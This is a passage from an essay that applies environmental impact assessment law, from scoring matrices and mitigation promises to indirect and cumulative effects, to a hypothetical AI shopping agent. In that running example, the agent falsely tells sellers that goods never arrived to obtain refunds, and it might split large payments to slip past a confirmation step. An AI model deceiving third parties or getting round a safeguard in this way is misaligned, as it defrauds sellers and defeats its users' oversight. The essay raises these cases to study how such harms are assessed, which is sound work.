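Suppose the shopping agent's developer has tested 10,000 bookings and found no unwanted ones, while a restaurant association has records of 900 tables that agents reserved but nobody used. Under a rule like California's, those records would probably be enough to require a full study. An agency following current US federal practice could instead rely on the developer's tests if it explained why.

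Under the fair argument rule, opponents need only one competent expert to force a long report, even for a project that turns out to be harmless.

### The scoring matrix

Assessors often use a scoring matrix to compare unlike effects. The US Geological Survey published an early one in 1971, a grid of 100 kinds of action against 88 features of the environment. In a common modern version, the assessor rates each effect's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. Effects whose scores reach a cut-off count as significant.

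For the shopping agent, suppose the cut-off is 10. A likelihood of 5 means "almost certain", 3 means "possible" and 1 means "rare". A severity of 2 means "minor" and 5 means "extreme".

| Effect | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate emails | 5 | 2 | 10 | Yes |
| Irreversible loss of savings | 3 | 5 | 15 | Yes |
| Irreversible loss of savings, with promised mitigation | 1 | 5 | 5 | No |

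The developer promises that the agent will ask users to confirm large payments, so the assessor lowers the likelihood of lost savings from "possible" to "rare" and drops the effect from the list. But nobody has tested the confirmation step. Users may approve requests without reading them, or the agent may split a large payment into several small ones. If the step fails, and all of the agent's serious acts cause losses of savings, 20 people a week will still lose money they can't recover.

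Calling a loss "rare" also leaves out the number of users. With 20 losses a week among 10 million people, each user would expect one about every 9,600 years, so an assessor thinking about one user could honestly call the loss rare. The company would still cause 1,040 losses a year. If the confirmation step prevented 90% of them, 104 a year would remain, and it would have to prevent 99.9% to get down to about one a year.

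A deeper flaw in the arithmetic is that the numbers from 1 to 5 are only ranks, so a severity of 5 need not be two and a half times as bad as a severity of 2. Suppose the agent sends 1,500 duplicate emails a week and each wastes 10 cents of somebody's time, for a total of $150. Twenty losses of $5,000 come to $100,000, more than 600 times as much, yet after the promised mitigation the emails score twice as high. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in 2008 that matrices of this kind can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

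A matrix is still useful as a record. It shows that the assessor considered an effect, and a reader can challenge the change from 3 to 1. To do so, the reader needs the scores before and after mitigation and the evidence for the difference.

### What happens to thresholds in practice

Numerical thresholds should make it harder for an assessor to dismiss an effect as insignificant. In *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, Murray, Wong and colleagues (2018) examined how thresholds worked in ten recent assessments from British Columbia, Canada. They recorded how assessors reached each judgement of significance, whether they used a threshold, and what they concluded if the project would exceed it.

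Assessors used thresholds for fewer than 10% of the "valued components", the things an assessment sets out to protect, such as air quality or a fish population. Whenever a predicted effect exceeded a threshold, they found a reason to call it not significant. The ten projects included the Northern Gateway oil pipeline, according to the University of British Columbia's *New environmental assessment law is an opportunity to put public trust back*, an interview with two of the researchers there.

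Some assessors justified their decisions by comparing the damage with a larger area or a longer period, and others used a less strict threshold or blamed uncertainty in the model. Gerald Singh, a co-author, told The Narwhal, a Canadian news outlet, that harm to the fish one community depends on looks smaller when compared with the whole species in the province. He said assessors also argued that more pollution would make no difference in an area already over the limit. Singh called this "scorched earth reasoning", because things can always get worse.

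A developer could excuse the shopping agent's side effects in the same ways. It could compare the empty restaurant tables with the whole restaurant trade, or adopt a competitor's looser limit. It could point out that people's inboxes are already full of unwanted email, or argue that a bad test result came from an unrealistic test.

Hegmann (2019) replied to the study in *The Insignificance of Thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment*, accusing the researchers of defaming practitioners and of failing to recognise how complex the work is. The researchers answered that the problem lay in the system and that complexity could not explain why the outcome was the same every time a threshold was exceeded. They also found that regulators' final decisions matched the judgements of significance in proponents' reports in 93–95% of cases.

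Ten assessments from one province can't show how common the practice is elsewhere, and briefly exceeding a threshold may do little harm. But if assessors had weighed each case neutrally, at least some of the exceedances should have counted as significant.

For *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally*, Singh, Lerner and colleagues (2020) read a larger sample of 68 impact statements from British Columbia, California, Veracruz in Mexico, Brazil, England and Wales, Queensland and New Zealand. The projects varied widely, but the median statement reported only two significant effects from the project itself.

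About 13 of the 68 statements gave the significance of effects both before and after mitigation. Their authors proposed mitigation for 447 significant effects and judged that 22 would still be significant afterwards. They reclassified the other 425, or 95%, as not significant. None of the 68 statements assessed both how well the mitigation would work and how uncertain that was. In a typical statement, between 5% and 11% of the measures had wording such as "where feasible", which left it unclear whether anyone would carry them out.

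All 68 statements relied on professional judgement for most or all of their decisions about significance, although 48% also used numerical thresholds for some effects. Of the 68, 69% did not clearly explain their criteria. New Zealand was the only country where affected people directly shaped the result. In five statements there, Māori teams identified the cultural values at risk and assessed the effects on them.

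These counts could be low for innocent reasons. Proponents may drop or redesign the most harmful projects before anybody writes a statement, and much of the mitigation may have worked. Singh and colleagues studied documents and did not visit the sites, so they could not tell how many of the 425 effects became minor, and the statements did not establish this either.

### Findings that depend on a promise

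Promised mitigation, such as the road's culverts, can let a US agency avoid a full impact statement. Practitioners call the result a mitigated finding of no significant impact. This can help the marsh, because it encourages the department to improve its design early. If the culverts don't work, though, the agency will have approved a significant effect without the full study that NEPA requires.

Courts have sometimes required agencies to support a finding of no significant impact with evidence. The National Park Service made such a finding when it planned to let up to 72% more cruise ships into Glacier Bay, Alaska, and it listed measures to protect whales and other wildlife. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Babbitt* (2001), a federal appeals court rejected the finding because the Park Service had no data showing that the measures would work and planned to study the effects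 only after letting the ships in.

Under NEPA, a promise usually becomes binding only when an agency writes it into a document such as a permit, grant agreement or contract. If the Army Corps of Engineers makes the culverts a condition of the permit to fill the marsh, it can act against the department for leaving them out. If the promise appears only in the assessment, it may be unenforceable. The Council's 2024 regulations required agencies to identify their authority to enforce this kind of mitigation and to prepare a plan for monitoring it, but the Council rescinded those requirements along with the rest of its NEPA regulations in 2025.

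California is stricter. The proponent has to agree to the changes before the agency publishes its proposed finding for comment, and the agency must make the measures enforceable and adopt a monitoring programme. In Europe, an authority that decides a project needs no assessment because of protective measures must name those measures in its decision. For sites under the EU's habitats directive, the Court of Justice ruled in *People Over Wind* (2018) that an authority may not count protective measures at all when it decides whether a project needs an assessment of its effects on the site. If the marsh were one of these sites, the department could not rely on the culverts to avoid the assessment, even if they would reduce the damage.

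The shopping agent's confirmation step is the same kind of promise. A developer can describe it in a system card and remove it in a software update a month later because users found it annoying. The step would be more reliable if a regulator or the developer's contract with a retailer required it. A bank could also impose its own spending limit, which neither the agent nor its developer could change.

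### Thresholds for an AI agent

A developer should set its thresholds for significant effects before it tests the agent, because a bad result is easier to excuse if the threshold is set afterwards. Under a similar rule for environmental studies, the US Army once told assessors to set the threshold of significance for each category of resource, according to PocketLaw's *§ 651.39 Significance*. The Army withdrew its environmental regulations in 2025.

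Anthropic released the version of Mythos 5 with the slightly worse safety scores. There would have been less room for interpretation if the company had decided in advance how large a gap would matter and run enough tests to detect it.

Some developers do publish thresholds in advance, but for much larger harms. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The shopping agent's $5.2 million a year in serious losses would fall far below that scale.

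A threshold is also useful only if the developer can test it. If the developer accepts no more than two serious acts a week, or one in 100 million actions, it would need about 300 million realistic test actions without a serious act to show with 95% confidence that the agent meets this threshold. That is more than the agent's whole workload for a week. Testing the mitigation is easier. If the confirmation step may fail in no more than one case in 1,000, about 3,000 staged attempts at a harmful payment without a failure would give the same confidence. That failure rate would reduce serious acts to about one a year, provided that the staged payments resemble real ones and that users refuse the harmful requests.

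The setting matters as much for an agent as it does for a project that affects a marsh. If a charity gave the same agent to 5,000 people with dementia to help them manage their money, at the assumed rates it would commit one unwanted act a week and one serious act about every two years. These numbers are small, but a victim might lose all their money and never notice. A threshold based on the number of users would miss this case, just as Ireland's thresholds missed small projects in sensitive places. Current AI laws rely heavily on size, measured by the computing used to train a model, which doesn't reflect who will use it. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶.

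Irreversible harm needs a separate trigger. In the matrix, an effect with a severity of 5 falls below the cut-off if somebody rates it "rare". The developer could instead treat every serious, irreversible effect as significant, whatever its score. It would then have to study the loss of savings in full, even if it trusted its confirmation step. The trigger needs a minimum level of harm, because even sending an email is irreversible.

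Guidance on fundamental rights already avoids some of the problems with scoring. Mantelero's May 2026 note for the European Commission's research ethics team is meant for scientists applying for EU research money. Rijo (2026), in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*, reports that the note's method grades the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. The grade depends on the probability of harm, the number of people at risk, the severity of the damage and the effort needed to repair it. The method uses no numerical scores and does not average results across rights.

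Averaging the grades could hide a serious problem. Suppose the shopping agent poses a very high risk to privacy, because it may reveal a user's illness to an employer, and a low risk to five other rights. If "low" counts as 1 and "very high" as 4, the average is 1.5, halfway between low and medium. With separate grades, the risk to privacy is still graded very high, and the developer has to deal with it.

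An earlier article, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), sets out a similar method and criticises how Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment handles mitigation. If a Canadian department reports enough safeguards, the assessment deducts 15% from its system's impact score. This can move a system that scores 55% from the third impact level to the second, which has lighter requirements, even if the safeguards do not address the system's worst effect.

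Using four grades still requires a lot of judgement, since somebody has to decide where "high" ends and "very high" begins. Experts can account for a sensitive setting, or for a type of harm that nobody expected when the thresholds were written. But outsiders often can't check the experts' judgement, as with the 69% of statements that lacked clear criteria. Thresholds are easier to check, but the assessors in British Columbia were free to disregard them.

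Ehrlich and Ross suggest combining thresholds with judgement. An effect that breaches an official standard should count as significant, but one that meets the standard may still be significant for other reasons. Under this rule, the shopping agent's developer could use judgement to add effects to the list of significant effects but not to remove any that crossed a threshold. Singh and colleagues recommend that an effect should stop counting as significant only when the promised mitigation has worked in relevant conditions. The loss of savings would therefore keep its score of 15 until tests showed that the confirmation step worked in those conditions.

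## Indirect effects and where the causal chain stops

An agency can judge how significant an effect is only if the study includes it. The drying marsh clearly belongs in the study of the invented road. It is harder to say whether the study should include houses that builders may later put up beside a new junction, because the transport department would not decide to build them.

### Direct, indirect and foreseeable effects

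Under the US regulations of 1978, a direct effect was one that an action caused at the same time and place. Indirect effects, which come later or farther away, counted only if they were reasonably foreseeable. The regulations' examples of indirect effects included population growth and changes in land use that a project encourages. If a road is built across a marsh, filling part of the marsh is a direct effect. A loss of fish downstream some years later is an indirect effect, and so are houses built because of the road.

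An effect can be reasonably foreseeable without being probable. In *Sierra Club v. Marsh* (1992), a case about a planned cargo port in Maine, a federal appeals court asked whether an effect was likely enough that "a person of ordinary prudence would take it into account". A 30% chance that the junction would bring 400 houses would probably meet this test, since a prudent official would want to know about it. The 2023 amendments to NEPA narrowed impact statements to "reasonably foreseeable" effects (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2023) but did not define the phrase. The European directive covers both direct and indirect effects without defining either term.

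Foreseeability limits how far an assessor must trace a causal chain only when the links are uncertain. A new road might lead to houses, the houses to commuters, the commuters to a wider road, and the wider road to a shopping centre. If each step has an 80% chance of following from the last, the shopping centre has a 41% chance of being built (0.8⁴). But if each step has a 99% chance, the tenth still has a 90% chance of happening, and an assessor relying on foreseeability alone would have to keep tracing effects. Courts have therefore looked for other limits.

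### Close causes and the power to prevent

In 1979 one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The other was shut down for refuelling at the time, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later considered letting it restart. A residents' association, People Against Nuclear Energy (PANE), argued that the Commission had to study the harm a restart would do to local people's mental health.

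The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Metropolitan Edison v. PANE* (1983). It accepted that mental health could count under NEPA, but required a "reasonably close causal relationship" between a change in the physical environment and the effect. It compared this to proximate cause, the rule in injury law that makes people liable only for the nearer consequences of their actions. The residents feared an accident that might never happen, and the Court held that a risk is not a change in the physical environment. It also thought the harm would plainly be too remote if residents' relatives in other states became ill with worry.

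The close-cause test allows for common sense, but it's hard to apply consistently because nobody can measure closeness. The Court told judges to look to the policies behind the law when deciding which effects are close enough to count.

*Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004) set a more definite limit. The United States had barred most Mexican lorries from travelling beyond a border zone since 1982, and President George W. Bush intended to lift the ban. The federal agency for lorry safety wrote rules for registering and inspecting the Mexican companies. Its environmental assessment covered the exhaust from roadside inspections, but not from the extra lorries that would enter the country.

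The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assessment. Only the President could lift the ban, and the agency had to register any company that met the safety and financial requirements. It could not turn lorries away because they polluted, so a study of the fumes could not have changed its decision. The Court held that an agency is not a legally relevant cause of an effect it has no legal power to prevent, even if the effect would not have happened without the agency's action.

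### The pipeline and the railway

In *Sierra Club v. FERC* (2017), a federal appeals court reviewed a decision by an agency with much wider powers, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). FERC had approved three connected pipelines to carry about a billion cubic feet of gas a day through Alabama and Georgia to Florida, mostly for power stations. FERC's impact statement did not estimate the greenhouse gases that the power stations would emit by burning the gas.

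The judges ordered FERC, by two votes to one, to estimate the emissions or explain specifically why it could not. Burning the gas was the whole purpose of the pipelines, so the emissions were foreseeable. FERC, unlike the lorry safety agency in *Public Citizen*, could also refuse a pipeline because it would do too much environmental harm. FERC objected that the total would depend on how much gas the utilities used and how much coal it replaced. The court answered that forecasting always requires assumptions, and that FERC could compare the emissions saved by burning less coal with the new emissions. The dissenting judge argued that Florida, not FERC, had the power to approve or refuse new power stations.

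After the ruling, FERC published the estimate, said it had no accepted way to tell whether the amount was significant, and approved the pipelines again in 2018.

The Supreme Court took up a similar dispute in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. Its impact statement ran to more than 3,600 pages, but a lower court found that the board had said too little about the extra oil drilling in the basin and the extra refining on the Gulf Coast.

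All eight justices who took part sided with the Board, but they gave two different reasons. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, held that the Board did not have to study the effects of separate projects. The oil wells and refineries were separate from the railway in time or place, and the Board did not regulate them. His example was houses that someone might build near a new highway. Under this rule, the agency responsible for the invented road could leave out the effects of the houses beside the junction.

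Justice Sotomayor and two colleagues relied on *Public Citizen*. In their view, railway law did not allow the Board to refuse a line because of harm from producing or using the goods it carried, so studying that harm would serve no purpose.

Sotomayor and Kavanaugh judged an agency's control differently. Sotomayor asked whether the agency could refuse the project because of the effect, as the appeals court had done in the pipeline case. Kavanaugh focused on whether the agency regulated the separate project that would cause the effect. FERC could refuse a pipeline but did not regulate the power stations, so a court applying Kavanaugh's reasoning would probably no longer require the estimate that the appeals court ordered in 2017.

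NEPA still covers indirect effects after *Seven County*. Waters (2026), in *How Federal Courts Set the Scope of NEPA review*, points out that an agency may not ignore an effect of its own project merely because it occurs later or farther away. If the embankment changed a river's flow and killed fish 30 kilometres downstream, the loss would still belong in the study.

### The test reported in the 2026 permitting act

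Waters (2026), in *What NEPA reform could mean for habitat review*, reports a stricter test in the bill that became the 2026 permitting act. As introduced in September, the bill would have required agencies to consider only effects with a reasonably close causal relationship to the immediate project, and to exclude effects that were speculative, separate in time or place, or related to other existing or future projects.

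The evidence that this test became law is weak. The reported wording closely matches a different bill, the SPEED Act, which the U.S. House passed in December 2025, and a House committee report on that bill contains almost the same list of exclusions. By contrast, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (Capito, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the sponsors' November text of the permitting act, begins by describing NEPA as a procedure for considering "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects".

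The Congressional Research Service mentions no new effects test in its summaries of the introduced bill's sections on purposes, definitions and levels of review. Opponents would have had good reason to attack such a test, but the lawyer David Bookbinder, a critic of the bill, did not include one in the three headings under which he grouped its main NEPA changes (Bookbinder (2026), in *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*). Environmental law scholars also did not include one by name among the twelve most harmful provisions they listed in *The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026*.

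The act might still contain a limit on effects. The introduced bill changed several of NEPA's definitions and added 15 more, and any of them could include such a limit. Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026), written in support of the bill, says the bill would "clarify NEPA's scope", but scope can also mean which projects need a review. For example, ENR and EPW Democrats' *Summary of Changes Contained in Substitute Amendment* describes an exclusion for transport projects with less than $10 million of federal money. A proponent who wants to rely on the reported test should first find it in the signed text of H.R. 2347.

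The SPEED Act's wording is also much stricter than the Supreme Court's rule. Under *Seven County*, the Board could choose whether to study the oil wells, but under the SPEED Act's wording, an agency "may not consider" them. Gottheimer, in *Amendment to H.R. 4776, as Reported*, proposed that agencies be "only required to consider" closely caused effects, so an agency could still include the houses beside the road if local people were worried about them.

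Other provisions in the November text could also narrow a study. Capito and colleagues refer to effects on the human environment "of the United States", which could leave out harm abroad. Bookbinder (2026) writes in *The Managers' Amendment to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* that agencies would also not have to consider research published after they announced a review. If hydrologists found a year into the road study that the marsh drained faster than anyone had thought, the agency could ignore the finding, even if it made the damage foreseeable.

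### Oil wells in Surrey and the North Sea

European courts have required assessors to follow the chain further. In *Finch v. Surrey County Council* (2024), the UK Supreme Court considered a plan to produce oil for about 20 years at Horse Hill in southern England. The developer's report covered the greenhouse gases from the site, about 141,000 tonnes over its lifetime, but left out the more than 10 million tonnes that would come from burning the oil. The council accepted the report and gave permission.

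The court ruled by three votes to two that the permission was unlawful. Everyone agreed that if the developer extracted the oil, somebody would almost certainly burn it. Lord Leggatt, for the majority, considered this the strongest kind of causal link, because extraction was both necessary and sufficient for the emissions from burning the oil. Refining the oil first did not break the link. It also did not matter where the oil was burned, because greenhouse gases affect the climate equally wherever they are released.

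The council had argued that the emissions were outside the developer's control. Leggatt replied that the developer could prevent all of them by leaving the oil in the ground. He also rejected the lower court's view that each planning authority could decide for itself whether the link was close enough, because two councils could then reach opposite conclusions on identical facts.

The majority did set a limit: assessors do not have to include an effect they could only guess at. For example, a steelworks' products might end up in cars, bridges or washing machines, and nobody can make a useful estimate of the emissions from all of them.

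Lord Sales, who dissented with Lord Richards, thought that the emissions came from other people's activities and were not effects of the oil project. He regarded the use of oil as a matter for national policy, which a county council had neither the knowledge nor the authority to settle. He also worried that the majority's rule could require consulting every other country, because the directive requires consultation with countries that a project may significantly affect, and climate change affects all of them.

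Sales had a fair point about the council's expertise, since a county planning department knows more about lorry noise than about world oil markets. But this estimate needed little expertise, because an assessor could multiply the tonnes of oil by a standard emission factor.

A year later, in May 2025, the EFTA Court, which interprets European economic law for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, reached the same conclusion in an advisory opinion. Greenpeace and a Norwegian youth organisation had challenged the approval of three North Sea fields, Breidablikk, Tyrving and Yggdrasil, and a Norwegian appeals court had asked for guidance. The EFTA Court advised that emissions from burning the oil and gas are effects of the project under the directive, even if the producer sells the fuel to someone else. Its opinions do not formally bind the national courts that ask for them.

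The facts of *Finch* and *Seven County* are similar, but the laws and the projects differ. The Surrey developer would produce the oil itself, while the railway would carry oil that other companies produced. The European directive expressly requires assessment of indirect effects. The US judges were interpreting a statute that refers to the effects of the "proposed agency action", and were concerned that long studies were delaying construction.

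### Should a study cover only what the decision-maker controls?

The argument for a limit based on control has three premises and a conclusion:

- An assessment exists to inform a decision.
- A fact can inform a decision only if the decision-maker can act on it.
- Decision-makers cannot act on effects they do not control.
- An assessment should therefore leave those effects out.

The first premise is too narrow, because the public and other officials also read environmental studies and can act on what they learn. The Supreme Court considered this in *Public Citizen* and said, correctly, that public comments could not give the lorry agency powers it lacked. But voters could have used an estimate of the fumes to press the President to keep the ban or Congress to set stricter exhaust limits.

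The second premise is sound if the decision-maker is the only reader. The lorry agency would have had little reason to pay for a study that nobody else would use.

The third premise depends on what "control" means. Surrey County Council couldn't stop motorists from burning petrol, but it could refuse permission for the oil wells. If control includes the power to refuse a project, a decision-maker controls far more than it directly regulates. In *Public Citizen*, the argument for leaving an effect out of the assessment was strong because the agency could neither regulate the effect directly nor refuse the activity that caused it.

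Supporters of the limit also argue on practical grounds that studying each extra link in the chain takes time and gives opponents another omission to sue over. If the railway study covered the oil wells and each well later had its own study, officials would examine the same damage twice. It seems more sensible to leave that work to the people who regulate the wells.

This works only if somebody studies the wells. NEPA does not cover a well on private land that needs no federal permit or money, and an official who reviews one well at a time may never see that a railway made hundreds of them profitable. If the railway study also leaves out the wells, nobody is responsible for assessing their combined damage. Other environmental laws may not require that assessment either. Bookbinder says the November text of the permitting act also narrowed the effects that the Army Corps of Engineers must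 consider when it writes general permits for filling wetlands.

The control argument is weaker still for a company, because a company can often choose how much control it has, while an agency's powers are set by legislation. The shopping agent's developer could rent its model to retailers and leave all the spending limits to them. A retailer could then say that it cannot change how the model behaves. Under a control test, both would seem justified in omitting the same harm from their assessments.

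A better rule would separate the duty to report an effect from the duty to fix it. The railway study could have estimated the number of extra wells without making the Board responsible for regulating them. Control would still matter in deciding who must pay for mitigation.

### Three effects of the shopping agent

To apply these tests to an AI agent, an assessor has to replace "a change in the physical environment" with something like "an action by the agent", and the permit with the developer's decision to release the agent.

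Suppose a user asks the agent to get a refund for a jacket that arrived late. The agent tells the seller that the jacket never arrived, and the seller refunds $80. The user did not ask the agent to lie, so the fraud is a side effect. If 40 of the 2,000 unwanted acts each week are false claims of this size, sellers lose $3,200 a week. The fraud is a direct effect because the agent itself deceives the seller, and every test would include it.

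The fraud is predictable, though a developer might call it speculative because only one action in five million is a false claim. With an average of 40 independent false claims a week, the chance of a week without any is e⁻⁴⁰, which is practically zero. Some sellers will almost certainly lose money, even if nobody can say which ones. The court in *Finch* likewise did not need to know which motorist would burn the oil.

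The second effect comes from shops, which notice that the agent tends to choose products with certain words in the description and rewrite their pages to steer it towards more expensive goods. Shops have adapted their websites to search engines for decades, so a developer should expect this. If the agent makes 20 million purchases a week and steering adds 50 cents to one in ten, users would lose $1 million a week, or $52 million a year. That is ten times the $5.2 million lost to costly and irreversible acts, even though the agent is doing what its users asked.

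A study modelled on *Seven County* could leave all of this out, because the shops make their own decisions and the developer doesn't run their websites. But the developer decides how the agent compares products, and can test the agent on pages written to mislead it and measure how much more the agent pays. This resembles the pipeline case more than the lorry case in that the developer has the power to prevent the effect.

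The third effect is the loss of jobs in customer service. Once most of a shop's enquiries come from software, the shop may start answering them with software too, and dismiss some of its staff. Suppose shops cut 5,000 of these jobs in the year after the release. They would have cut some of them anyway because of their own chatbots, poor sales or call centres moving abroad. The developer could not honestly attribute all 5,000 to its agent, and would struggle to say whether the agent's share was 50 or 2,000, which makes this case closer to the steelworks than to the oil wells.

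The 1978 regulations did not require an impact statement for economic or social effects alone. That rule made sense for an environmental law, but it is a poor reason to leave job losses out of a study of an AI agent, whose main effects are likely to be economic and social.

The table shows how each test would probably treat the three effects if the developer were writing the assessment.

| Test | Defrauded seller | Shops steering agents | Lost customer service jobs |
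|---|---|---|---|
| Close cause (*PANE*) | Included | Arguable; the agent creates the incentive, but shops act on it | Excluded as too remote |
| Power to prevent, including by refusing the project (*Public Citizen*, *Sierra Club v. FERC*) | Included | Included | Included if foreseeable, with an estimate or a reason for not giving one |
| Separate projects (*Seven County*) | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
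| Test reported in the 2026 act | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
| Near-certain result that an assessor can estimate (*Finch*) | Included | Included if tests support an estimate | Probably excluded, because there are too many other causes |

### Tests for developers, deployers and regulators

A developer can delay or cancel a release for any reason, so it can't use the excuse that succeeded in *Public Citizen*. The standard from *Sierra Club v. FERC* fits this situation best. The developer would have to estimate each foreseeable effect that it could prevent by changing or withholding the agent, or explain specifically why it can't make an estimate. For the shopping agent, that means measuring false refund claims and steering before release. For job losses, the developer could describe how they would come about, publish its data on the enquiries the agent handles, and say that it cannot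 give a reliable total. Under this standard, a developer may too readily claim that an estimate is impossible, so somebody outside the company has to be able to challenge its explanation.

A deployer usually knows less about the model than the developer does, and more about the people who will use it. The charity that gives the agent to 5,000 people with dementia, for example, cannot forecast national employment, and a duty to try would take money from work it can do well. The close-cause test from *PANE* is a reasonable limit for the charity's study, which should cover its clients, their families and the businesses they deal with. The charity should also tell the developer about harm that it notices but can't prevent. If several clients' agents make false claims, the developer may be able to correct the fault for all 10 million users.

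Regulators need different tests for different tasks. When a regulator decides whether to allow one product, the law may limit the reasons it can use. A data protection authority, for example, generally can't block an agent because it would put call centre staff out of work. The *Public Citizen* test suits that decision, because a long study of employment would not change the outcome.

A regulator that monitors the whole market should study any reasonably foreseeable effect, even one it has no power to prevent. This includes job losses that one developer cannot separate from those caused by others. The regulator can collect figures from many developers and shops, and it can report to legislators, who can create new powers. A rule against considering effects "separate in time or place" would exclude most of what only a regulator can see.

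## Cumulative effects of many projects

If several companies release agents that each put a few call centre workers out of a job, no company's own study will show the total. Environmental assessors call this total a cumulative effect. The 1978 US regulations defined it as a project's impact added to those of other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, no matter who carries them out. The definition, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), includes actions that are "individually minor but collectively significant".

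### What makes an effect cumulative

An assessor finds indirect effects by following the consequences of one project, but finds cumulative effects by starting with whatever is at risk and looking for everything that puts pressure on it. If builders put up houses beside the junction because of the invented road, the houses are an indirect effect. A quarry on the far side of the marsh would open with or without the road, so it isn't an effect of the road. But if the quarry pumps out groundwater, it drains the same marsh, and the birds' loss of habitat to both projects is a cumulative effect.

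A cumulative effect also differs from the effect of one project that its proponent has split into parts. If the transport department applied separately for three short sections of road, it would still have the plans for all three and could assess them together. The Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR 1508.27* (1978) did not let an agency avoid a finding of significance for an action by "breaking it down into small component parts". By contrast, the department and the quarry company share no plans, and neither can stop the other.

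Some cumulative effects add up. If the road removes 12 of the marsh's 40 pairs of birds and the quarry removes another 10, 18 remain. Other effects interact. Warm water from a power station holds less oxygen, and bacteria that feed on sewage use up oxygen, so the two together can suffocate fish that would survive either one alone.

An effect may also pass a tipping point. Suppose the birds need at least 15 pairs to drive foxes and crows away from their nests. A third project that removed only five pairs would leave 13, too few to defend the colony, and the marsh would lose all 18.

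### The method, step by step

*The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada* (Duinker and Greig, 2006) gives the example of a proposed power station that would take 35% of a river's flow in dry months. A factory upstream already takes 40%, and the fish show no ill effects as long as 30% of the flow remains.

The assessor first chooses a valued component to protect, in this case the fish. Canadian specialists introduced the concept of valued components in the early 1980s, after studies that tried to cover everything had examined few things properly.

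Next, the assessor sets the study's limits in space and time. The fish live throughout the river, so the study should cover the river basin and not just the county that issues the permit. It should also cover at least the period the power station will run, perhaps forty years.

The assessor then lists all the pressures on the fish. The station's intake would kill some of them and its outflow would warm the water. The factory takes its 40%, pollutants flow in from upstream, and anglers fish there every weekend. The list should also include projects that other companies are likely to build.

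After completing the list, the assessor estimates the condition of the fish under all these pressures, with and without the power station. If the assessor considers only the flow, 60% remains without the station and the fish are safe. With the station, only 25% remains, which would devastate them. An assessor studying either project alone would have found no harm, because the fish can withstand the loss of up to 70% of the flow.

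The last step is to judge the new project's share. The station would account for 47% of the water taken (35 ÷ 75). But the fish would be safe without it, so the assessor could also blame it for the whole loss. If the company had built the station first, the assessor could use the same reasoning to blame the factory for the whole loss. A study should therefore report the total as well as the share.

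### Why Canadian practice failed

Since 1995, Canada has required federal assessments to consider cumulative effects. After working on such studies for about two decades, Duinker and Greig concluded that the studies were doing "more damage than good". The legal requirement let people believe that fish were being protected.

Their main complaint was that the law gave the task to the wrong party, the project's proponent. A proponent wants approval for one project at a reasonable cost and has little reason to study what other companies might build. The usual study assessed the project alone and then added a token chapter on cumulative effects. If the assessor had already dismissed each small effect, that chapter had no effects left to add up.

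Assessors also lacked information. Nobody knew the tipping points for most species, and finding them takes more time and requires studying a larger area than the assessment of a single project allows. Some assessors could not get other companies' confidential plans and did not want to invent the details, so they could not do a serious analysis. Others looked only a few years ahead or tried to predict a single "most likely" future.

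Assessing each project separately can miss the combined harm of many projects. For example, the assessment of the Kearl oil sands project in Alberta forecast that the project would release 0.5% of Canada's annual greenhouse gas emissions, which means 200 projects of that size would emit as much as the whole country. The assessment concluded that significant harm from the project was unlikely.

Duinker and Greig drew on their experience rather than a sample of studies, although they cited an earlier review of 12 Canadian assessments that also found weak analysis. Ten years later, *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways* (Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker, 2016) still described progress as slow. Duinker co-wrote both articles, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

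### Coal mines on the Great Plains

In the early 1970s, companies wanted to mine federal coal in Montana, Wyoming and the Dakotas. Environmental groups sued to make the government prepare a single impact statement for the whole region. In *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them. NEPA requires a statement on a proposal, and nobody had proposed a plan for the region, only local projects and a national leasing programme. The Court reasoned that without a regional plan, officials could not predict how much mining there would be.

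The Court did hold that when several proposals with a "cumulative or synergistic environmental impact" on a region are pending before an agency at the same time, the agency must consider them together. But the agency decides how large the region is, and judges may overrule it only if its choice is arbitrary. The government had told the Court that the Northern Great Plains contained just 30 active or proposed mines in 90,000 square miles, few of them within 50 miles of another.

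This duty covers formal proposals, but not projects that companies are still planning. The Court expected later studies to treat earlier mines as part of the existing environment. By the time of a later study, those mines may already be operating, and the agency can refuse only the next one. Justice Marshall, who dissented in part, argued that if judges have to wait for a formal proposal, they will often be too late to provide a good remedy.

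The 1978 regulations went further than *Kleppe* because they also covered foreseeable projects that nobody had formally proposed. The Council on Environmental Quality repealed the definition of cumulative impact in 2020 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). It restored cumulative effects in 2022, then withdrew all its regulations in 2025.

On June 18, 2025, FERC, the pipeline regulator, dropped its own requirement to include cumulative effects in NEPA studies. Waters reports that the agency cited both *Seven County* and the earlier regulatory changes. The decision binds no other agency. Several pipelines may still be polluting the same town, but FERC no longer has to study whether they are.

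*Kleppe* interpreted the statute itself, so it survived the end of the regulations. But its practical force is uncertain, because *Seven County* lets agencies leave out separate projects, and the test reported in the 2026 permitting act, if it became law, would exclude their effects altogether. California's own environmental law still requires the analysis, so Caltrans, the state transport department, has kept its *Guidance for Preparers of Cumulative Impact Analysis* online.

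### Gas wells and a treaty in British Columbia

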